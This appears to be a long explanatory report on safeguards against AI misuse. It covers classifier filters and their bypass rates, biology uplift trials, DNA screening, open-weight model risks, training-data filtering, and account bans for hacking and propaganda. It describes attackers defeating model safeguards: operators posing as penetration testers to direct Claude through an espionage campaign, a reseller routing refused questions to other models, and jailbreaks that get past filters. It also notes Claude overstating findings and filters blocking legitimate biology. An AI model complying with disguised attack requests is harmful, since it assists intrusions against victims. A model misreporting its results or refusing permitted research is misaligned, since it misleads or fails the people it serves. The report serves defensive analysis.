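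Outside testers have found the same trend and the same limit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found a general bypass in every system it has examined, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from minutes to several hours according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. That will stop most curious people, but not do much to stop an expert team with a month to spare unless the developer notices and fixes the bypass. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that fixing bypasses it had learned of privately was taking longer than it had hoped.

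Filtering has become much cheaper and interferes less with ordinary use. The first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the share of traffic flagged to 0.05% and computing costs to a fortieth of those of a single combined check. Based on their other figures, that is roughly 1% of the cost of running the model.

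Those low figures apply to a filter with a narrow target. Fable 5's launch filters covered far more, including nearly all of biology. *Anthropic says these topics are too dangerous* (2026) reports that outside testers found no general bypass in over 1,000 hours, but that harmless requests set off the filters in up to 5% of sessions. This rate is not directly comparable to the 0.05%, because a session can contain many exchanges and the 5% also covers other subjects. Still, most of the difference probably comes from what the company chose to block rather than from how good the classifier was.

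The results of all these tests also apply only when the filter is on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's biological filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors that hired them could not have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker. One setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so restriction and accountability both failed. When Anthropic later searched the raw transcripts, it found no clear misuse. It nevertheless raised its assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low" in February 2026, partly because a gap this large suggested there might be others.

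### Does the help make a difference?

A filter prevents harm only if the model's answers would have helped someone cause it. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants had to work out for themselves how to do a series of tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

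Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded somewhat more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and got further through most procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

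This is reassuring about novices with mid-2025 models, but less so than the headline result suggests. Forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants also had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The trial could therefore understate how useful AI is, if AI helps with buying and setting up equipment, or it could mean that the real barriers are ones AI can't help with.

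The effects are much larger in written tests. AISI found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. In one of Anthropic's trials, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, and those with only the internet scored 25%, though every plan contained errors that would have made it fail. The laboratory trial suggests that beginners find it harder to carry out a plan than to write a good one.

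Models have improved since. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user help that they couldn't get anywhere else. The company's main worry is now misuse by trained scientists as much as by beginners. But The Next Web reports that in August 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for the most dangerous biological capability from whether a model could "significantly help" an attacker to whether it can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic says its models may meet the old threshold but do not meet the new one.

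The new wording may be reasonable, since almost any capable assistant helps somewhat. But it is hard to hold a developer to its commitments if it rewrites thresholds as its models approach them. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of the assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, calls for more trials with human participants and independent assessments of the risk.

### Five cases with no proven intent

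Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five biological projects that the company's investigators found on its systems. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and it withholds their names and countries. All of them had used Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer it, or through resellers that hid the scientists' identities.

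| Research | What the filters did | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked a grant application | The operator of the reseller platform regained access within days of a ban |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Blocked the work on stronger models | The researcher got mostly clerical help from the weakest ones |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | Let the work through, because it aimed to weaken the virus | Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
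| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | Mostly let the work through | Anthropic banned the account for evading its regional limits |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Mostly let the work through | Anthropic banned two accounts for the same reason |

In three of the five cases, the filters let most or all of the work through. News reports still treated the five cases as a success for the safeguards, and ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) is typical. Anthropic says the filters worked as intended in the last two cases, because it had built them to stop novices from making known weapons, not to judge new research by professionals.

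The chikungunya case also offers a rare look at displacement, because the platform's operator used Claude to write the software that sent refused questions to more permissive models from other companies. The operator tested that these questions did not reach Claude. The filter made the virus research more awkward but did not stop it, and Claude later helped edit some of the results. In the bird flu case, the researcher used an older Claude model instead. Anthropic thinks it gave much less help than a newer one would have, so the displacement was benign if the researcher was an offender at all.

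The same five cases show how restriction can hinder science. The venom project was a search for painkillers and antidepressants, which is plausible because the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on a snake venom that makes blood pressure collapse. Studying how bird flu adapts to mammals could help to detect a dangerous natural strain early. Anthropic could not establish what any of the scientists ultimately wanted, and most of the bans would have been equally valid under its rules if the work had been entirely medical. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

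The filters also hinder users in permitted countries. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from researchers when Fable 5 began to send their questions to a weaker model. An update in August 2026 cut these diversions by about 85% for biology, mainly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. Fable 5 still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic says professional biologists and drug developers therefore can't yet use it for their research.

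Anthropic concludes that no filter can permit all the beneficial work and block all the harmful work, because the questions are often identical. It wants to offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to verified users and to keep enough records to detect misuse. Access would then depend on who users are rather than what they ask. This would help a university laboratory that can prove its credentials, and it would make the checks more accurate if legitimate and dangerous researchers tend to work in different places. The chikungunya case shows why verification is difficult, since the application presented the work as civilian and reviewers became suspicious partly because a military institute was to carry it out. A scientist in a secret weapons programme may have an excellent publication record and a respectable employer, and may not know what the programme is for.

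### Screening orders for DNA

Building a virus takes materials as well as advice. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening restricts a physical input, as controls on methamphetamine ingredients do. It can work whether the buyer learned from a chatbot, a textbook or a doctorate, and a supplier can refuse a suspicious order without blocking anyone's questions about biology.

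The published tests show serious gaps. In 2024 Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled its orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The fragments were harmless by themselves and the customer was a real research group, so a terrorist might not have done as well. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in the journal *Science* that screening software had missed many computer-designed variants of dangerous proteins. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. The team tested only the software and did not make the proteins.

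The law has been weaker than the technology. A 2024 US framework required only buyers spending federal research money to use suppliers that screen their orders. In May 2025 a presidential order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it, and they missed the deadline. British guidance from 2024 is voluntary. Under rules like these, a supplier that skips screening saves money and may win customers who dislike delays, which puts firms that do screen at a disadvantage.

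An attacker can get around either DNA screening or AI filters by finding one careless supplier. But a DNA company must make and ship something for every order, so if all suppliers had to screen, a new rule could still restrict future supply, as the action against ephedrine suppliers did in 1995. Nobody can take back an explanation that a model has already given. Screening therefore complements filters well, particularly against attackers who already have the knowledge, but it won't help against someone who can make DNA themselves or take a virus from nature or a laboratory.

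### Is the information available anyway?

Critics often argue that filters guard information that is already public. The laboratory trial partly supports this, since the people with only the internet did about as well on the core tasks. So does the chikungunya case, where other companies' models would answer. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about how soon downloadable models catch up, any advantage from a filter will also be brief.

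The usual reply is that finding, checking and combining scattered information takes effort, and extra effort makes people give up. Evidence on burglars and buyers of DDoS attacks supports this for casual offenders, but it is weaker support for the same claim about people prepared to spend months building a weapon. A filter probably works more by making these people likely to fail than by changing their minds.

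Filters may well hinder non-experts even if they can sometimes be bypassed. Anthropic thinks a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a bypass that works only once or for a few days is not enough. Bypasses can also make the model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. A beginner who can't recognise a wrong answer may be worse off with such a model than with a textbook, though the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find less damaging methods.

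If AI makes success at a laboratory task 1.4 times as likely, as Hong and colleagues estimate, a perfect filter would prevent roughly 30% of the successes among people who would otherwise use AI. At the top of their range, it would prevent about 60%, and at the bottom, none. These figures come from one set of tasks and from models that are now well out of date, and newer models probably help more.

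For an attack that could kill millions, a 30% reduction easily justifies a narrow filter that adds about 1% to computing and flags one exchange in 2,000. The case for blocking most of professional biology is much less certain, because blocking it also delays medicines and vaccines, and nobody has measured by how much. Either kind of filter loses most of its value once an attacker can get an equally capable model without a filter.

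## Models whose weights anyone can download

An AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and software to run it. Anyone can download the file for an open-weight model, but the classifier and the log remain on the developer's server. The developer has no account to ban and often doesn't know who the user is.

A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but anyone with the weights can remove it through further training, and often they don't need to. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking and risky biology tasks it was given by SaferAI, a nonprofit. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the next version's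 safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which published that study, competes with Z.ai, but SaferAI's result is consistent with it.

A developer can still restrict access before it publishes a model's weights. In August 2026 Z.ai was giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By October the model was widely available, and Z.ai had permanently lost the ability to restrict who could use it.

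Some accountability also remains when people use a model through a hosting company, which can keep logs and close accounts. The weights of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, take up 1.4 terabytes, Forkast reports. That is far too much for an ordinary home computer, so many people will use a host. Kimi K3's licence requires some hosting companies to sign an agreement with Moonshot, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But an organisation with enough hardware can run the model offline, where neither Moonshot nor a host can see what it does.

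Only two options remain for dealing with people who misuse downloaded models. Developers can build a restriction into the weights, so that the model lacks the dangerous ability no matter who runs it. Otherwise, the police have to investigate the harm itself, for example by following a ransom payment, which they can do without knowing which model wrote the malware.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to build in such a restriction when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The model is Kimi K3 with much more training, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports gains in every subject, including hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model got steadily better at attacking software during this training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security exercises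 among the model's practice tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

Moonshot also trained a version without the removal, for comparison. It tested how many recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, each model could turn into a working attack within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

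| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The extra training added 57 points, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

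A difference in percentage points can look smaller than it is when both success rates are high. The released model fails on 19% of tasks, twice as many as the unfiltered version. But an attacker often has several flaws to choose from. If success on one flaw were independent of success on another, the released model would have a 96% chance of exploiting at least one of two, compared with 99% for the unfiltered version.

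The removal probably achieved so little because hacking is largely programming. A model that gets better at reading code and testing guesses about it will also get better at breaking it, and Moonshot could not remove programming from a model it sells mainly to programmers. Timing may also have mattered, because Moonshot filtered the material it added to Kimi K3, and this would not have erased the security knowledge already in the model.

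The removal looks better once other downloadable models are considered. An offender could already download DeepSeek's model, which scored 85.7%. The unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have raised the best downloadable score in this comparison to 90.5%, while the released version left it unchanged. So the removal kept offenders from downloading a model that scored about five points higher on hacking, at least until another developer releases a better one.

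Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). It added that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This rule is flawed because it compares only ability and ignores the filters and logs that a closed model has and a downloaded one lacks. The rule also permits more every time a closed developer releases a stronger model, so general progress can soon outweigh whatever Moonshot's filtering removed.

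### Filtering biology before training

Filtering may work better for biology, where an attacker depends more on specialised knowledge that a developer can leave out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter looked for suspicious terms and could pass the documents it found to a classifier for a closer check. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

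The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and no worse on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models protected by earlier methods, in which developers train a model on everything and then try to suppress the dangerous knowledge. This is probably because suppressed knowledge is still in the weights, where a little retraining can expose it, while a model that never read the material has to learn it from scratch.

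Filtering gave much weaker protection when someone supplied the missing information at the time of use, because a filtered model could still use relevant text that a search tool gave it. Filtering therefore helps most against people who don't know what to look for, and less against an attacker who has found the right papers and needs help understanding them.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Anthropic reported that removing text about weapons of mass destruction reduced a model's advantage over random guessing on harmful questions by a third, without harming its useful abilities. But filters miss some harmful documents, and a large model may learn a lot from a few of them. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tried to confine what a model learned about biology to a separate set of parameters, which they could then delete. This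 method handled mislabelled documents better than ordinary filtering did. Restoring the deleted knowledge took seven times as much retraining as restoring knowledge that a common unlearning method had removed from a finished model.

It is unclear whether any of this works for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. A model that size might work out some of the missing biology from the rest of the science, much as K3.1 Pro seems to have learned a lot of hacking from ordinary programming.

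Filtering training data also has a lasting downside for legitimate users. The provider of a hosted model can exempt verified virologists from its filters, but a model that never learned virology can't help them with it unless someone trains it again or supplies the information.

### How much time restriction buys

Filters on a hosted model lose most of their value once an equally capable model is available without them. The capability gap between closed and open-weight models is therefore a rough measure of how much restricting hosted models can help prevent misuse.

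To estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, researchers take an open-weight model's score and look up when a closed model first reached it. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using general scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Barry used an index of hacking ability from the research organisation Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model on that index in October 2026, GLM-5.3, had a score that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

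Part of the difference comes from which ability is measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap in general ability since January 2026 at four months, which is shorter than the gap Epoch AI finds for hacking. Epoch AI equates the four-month gap to 8 points on its general index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The estimates also cover different models. Barry's came out a week before K3.1 Pro was released. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested K3.1 Pro on simulated company networks and found that it performed about as well as a closed model from June 2026, which implies a gap of four to five months. AISI's earlier *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

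| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4–5 months |

Even within hacking, the gap depends on the task. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, slightly ahead of Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On a test of exploiting flaws, it scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. Open-weight models had caught up on one step of an attack but were well behind on another, a difference that is lost when the gap is given as a single figure in months.

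OpenAI and Anthropic's technical lead is longer than the gap between release dates suggests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out that they tend to take months to release a finished model, while Z.ai probably releases its models within days. Release dates still matter more for misuse, because most offenders can't use an unreleased model. Benchmarks may also overstate how capable open-weight models are. A reader's comment on *How far behind are open models* notes that in November 2025 METR, which measures how long a task a model can complete, put Kimi K2 level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was then about nine months old.

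An offender who wants to run a model at home has to wait longer for the same capabilities than one who can rent a data centre. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the best closed models within a year.

Defenders have already used such a delay. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3, which has similarly strong abilities, came out about four months later.

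Suppose offenders with a new capability would do $10 million of damage a month. Delaying their access by four months would prevent $40 million of damage. If defenders use the delay to halve the later damage, the delay would prevent another $5 million a month until defenders would have halved it anyway.

Finding a flaw also doesn't protect users until they receive the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 some security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. A victim only had to load a web page. Defenders with early access to a better model can therefore lose some of their advantage if they publish fixes before delivering them.

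### The case for releasing weights

Open-weight models let people use AI without sending their data to another company. A hospital can run one on its own computers and adapt it to its own records. Safety researchers can retrain the model and examine its internal workings, as O'Brien and colleagues did. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, open-weight models are also much cheaper to run, which matters to organisations that can't afford the best closed ones.

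Open-weight models can also improve security. eWeek reports that Z.ai has published a record of 2,436 flaws it found in 269 open-source projects. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. Fasano and colleagues, who criticise GLM-5.3's safeguards, accept that defenders can benefit from the model's abilities.

The argument that open weights help defenders is stronger for software than for biology. A defender can use the same model as the attacker to find a flaw first, and a fix can reach millions of computers quickly, but a model that helps someone make a virus more dangerous does not give everyone else a vaccine. So a developer could reasonably publish a model that is good at programming while removing much of what it knows about pathogens.

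Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that governments can no longer keep advanced hacking abilities away from malicious users. That seems right for any ability that an open-weight model already has. Restricting the next closed model may still be useful, because it can delay malicious users' access to new abilities by a few months.

Rules in one country would not be enough to stop open release. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an American law would do little to stop their release. In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws. It is unclear whether such rules would cover a general model that is good at both.

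### Which models offenders choose

There is very little direct evidence that restrictions on hosted models push offenders towards open-weight ones. The chikungunya case in the previous section is one of the clearest examples of switching, but the scientists' intent was unproven and the other companies' models may not have been open-weight.

Axios reports that in August 2026 researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is software that directs a model through a series of steps, and open-source agent software can also run on a closed model. The report doesn't establish that the attackers chose their tools because another model had refused their requests.

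Cato Networks (2025), in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, examined two chatbots sold to criminals and advertised as uncensored. One ran on Grok, a hosted model from xAI, and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. At least one seller therefore chose to get around a hosted model's safeguards even though open weights were available. Two products are too few to show which choice is more common.

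Offenders may also have had little reason to switch. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) writes that attackers use AI for jobs it does well, such as improving phishing messages and cloning websites. He had seen little evidence that they routinely use it to find flaws unknown to the software's maker, and suggests they don't need to while flaws several years old still work. On his account, attackers avoid extra work unless something forces them to do it, which fits the simple model of the offender's choice.

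Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in autumn 2026, nicknamed "Black October", as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. But a disclosure only shows that someone found a flaw, not whether a criminal exploited it or which model helped. Lambert also thinks the strain on security teams may mean the system is working, since people are putting more effort into fixing software.

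Published cases probably understate how often offenders use open-weight models. Companies that host models can search their logs for misuse and report what they find, but nobody has a similar log for a model on an offender's own computer. Police could partly fill this gap by recording which models they find on the computers they seize.

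## Finding and banning accounts used for hacking and propaganda

When a company finds misuse in the logs of a model it hosts, it can close the account, warn the victims and tell the authorities. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published reports of doing this, mostly in cases of hacking and propaganda.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, a tool that lets its model write programs and run commands. It attributed the activity to a group working for the Chinese state, which it labelled GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of attempts succeeded.

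People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to attacking them. Claude did the rest, which Anthropic puts at 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. Anthropic based the estimate partly on the speed of the requests, which at times reached several per second. The estimate measures only effort, and the campaign could not go ahead without the few human decisions. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and described public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its claims.

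Refusal training did not prevent any of this, because the requests passed as defensive work. The operators said they worked for security companies and were testing a client's defences. Real testers do many of the same things with the network owner's permission.

The duration and volume of the activity exposed the campaign. Anthropic then spent ten days working out which accounts and organisations were involved, using Claude to analyse the records. It banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations, and shared its findings with the authorities and other companies. Afterwards it improved the classifiers that detect hacking, so an investigation under the accountability strategy led to a tighter restriction.

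Warning the victims may have mattered more than banning the accounts. Anthropic found signs that the group had given other teams its access to the victims' networks. A network's owner who knows about a break-in can remove the intruders, which closing a Claude account does not do.

The only penalty Anthropic reports is that the group lost its accounts. That probably meant little to people whose own government wanted the break-ins, so the ban worked mainly as a restriction. The group lost access to the model but kept its other tools, which were mostly ordinary open-source programs for security testing, tied together by software it had written itself.

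### How long misuse runs before a ban

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a much larger group of offenders, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches 13,873 recorded actions to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Two-thirds of the accounts (560) had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 had used it to move from machine to machine inside a network they had already entered, and these tended to be the most dangerous users.

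Each account also got a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. GTG-1002 scored 100 but used about as many techniques as many medium-risk accounts, so a detector that only counted techniques would not have singled it out.

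The study measures what the accounts did, but not how long they ran before detection or what happened to their owners. It also can't show how much misuse Anthropic catches. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the 832 accounts are only the banned ones with enough detail to analyse. The sample could look the same whether Anthropic catches half of the hackers who use Claude, missing one for every one it bans, or a tenth, missing nine for every one.

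Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, which also contained the five biological cases, gives the duration of a few cases. Several of the hackers it describes used stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. People linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money for it, used one company's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A lone French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to attack European political parties, media and think tanks for a month. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records from one of them, including people's political opinions.

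Weeks are a long time compared with the attacks. In one ShinyHunters case, the attackers went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A company that takes days to notice can still reduce the number of victims, but it will usually be too late to protect the first ones.

Stolen keys also make attribution harder, since the log identifies the customer whose key was stolen. Cancelling the key stops the attack, but it interrupts the work of a company that did nothing wrong, and the thief may have other keys.

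### Who comes back, and who gets arrested

Some banned users return. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news for supporters of the Awami League, which had lost power in 2024. Anthropic banned the accounts and built new detectors because it expected the same person to try again. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) includes a case labeled "recidivist" influence activity.

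Others move between companies. After OpenAI shared a tip about returning offenders on its own platform, Anthropic found an account that was writing batches of 50 political tweets for a campaign in Kenya. In October 2025, OpenAI reported a link between an operation that Anthropic had disrupted and an actor that OpenAI had disrupted a year earlier. Some offenders don't need to move. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that they may use different models for different parts of their work, in which case a ban takes away only one of their tools.

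These cases show that displacement happens, but not how often, because a company can count a returning user only if somebody recognises them.

A ban also can't undo what the model has already produced. One consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. By the time Anthropic closed the account, the system was running on the service's own computers with a local model, so the ban stopped further design work but left the surveillance in place.

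Anthropic says it shared information with governments where appropriate, but its accounts of the hacking and influence cases mention no arrests, even where it identified those responsible. It identified two members of a Chinese hacking operation that had targeted about fifty organisations as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and knew that one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. It also traced a network of fake news sites to a named French advertising agency, and a platform for manipulating elections to a named company in Istanbul.

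Criminal investigations are slow and often secret, so some arrests may still follow. But someone reading these reports to judge the risk of misusing Claude would learn that they might lose an account and find no example of anyone going to prison. This is a weak deterrent. Reporting a user to the police is a separate decision from banning them and has its own difficulties.

### Propaganda campaigns

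The September 2026 report also describes nine influence operations, in which people hid who was behind political messages. Anthropic rated eight of them on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far a campaign spreads. Category 1 campaigns stay within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider reach.

| Operation | How Anthropic found it | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-government tweets in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | 1 |
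| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Its own investigations | 2 |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Its own detection | 2 |
| Campaign linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Its own investigations | 2 |
| Campaigns linked to three Iranian state bodies | Its own investigations | 3 |
| Fake news for rural audiences in Bangladesh | Its own investigations | 3 |
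| Campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Its own investigations | 3 |
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Tip from outside researchers | 4 |
| Articles and scripts for Russian state media | Its own detection | Not rated |

Two of the nine cases began with outside tips, so even a company with complete logs depends on other people to tell it where to look. The table also suggests that finding an audience for propaganda is harder than writing it. The French agency's sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and attracted little visible interest. The radio campaign reached further because it had a station to broadcast its material.

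Anthropic says it stopped several operations before they could build an audience. This is plausible because people often use a model to plan a campaign before they publish anything. But many campaigns would have failed anyway, so the operations' low ratings are weak evidence of the bans' effect.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two campaigns that had reached further. Johnson's (2026) *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* reports that OpenAI rated them 4 and 5 at their widest reach, and that they were the first it had reported as high-impact.

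The campaign in Category 5 was Russian and mostly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators controlled the Social Research Center through a fake identity. Its local employees apparently did honest research and did not know they were working for Russians. The operators also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough that officials denied them.

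The Iranian operators pitched articles to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles, dated from July 2025 to October 2026, in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which drew few replies and rated only a 2.

Most of the Russian operators' requests to ChatGPT were not harmful in themselves. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they mainly used it to write progress reports for an unknown superior, and OpenAI usually did not see them using it to create campaign material. A filter would have no reason to block a progress report. Yet these reports helped OpenAI connect Russia to campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to it (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI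 caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*). Logging has this advantage over refusal safeguards. The reports were not entirely reliable, though, because the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

The bans probably did limited damage. OpenAI says both operations closely resembled operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier, so the operators could continue more slowly without ChatGPT. Publicity may have hurt them more. Editors who know about the invented journalists can reject their articles, and the centre's employees can find out whom they have been working for. OpenAI also shared information on both campaigns with the authorities.

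Readers can't calculate a success rate from either company's reports, because each company chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. That makes them more serious than average, but a company may also prefer cases that make its investigators look good, and it can't publish those it missed. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, or one a month, which could be most of those on ChatGPT or a small fraction. More useful figures would be the typical time between the first misuse and the ban, and the share of banned users the company later recognised on another account.

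### Why intent is a poor basis for refusing security requests

The GTG-1002 operators lied about their purpose, and a model has no dependable way to check such a claim. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much a stated purpose can matter. Three leading models refused one request but complied with another that began differently and asked for exactly the same actions. A rule based on stated intent therefore catches attackers who are honest about their intent, and may also block defenders who describe their work in alarming terms.

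Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Irregular, propose that models ignore the stated purpose and judge the technical content. They developed five questions with security experts:

- *How much of an attack would the model carry out?* Checking a program for flaws contributes little. Writing an attack on those flaws contributes much more, and finding victims and attacking them is nearly the whole job.
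- *How much harm could the attack do?* This covers its likely and worst effects, how far it could spread and whether anyone could reverse the damage.
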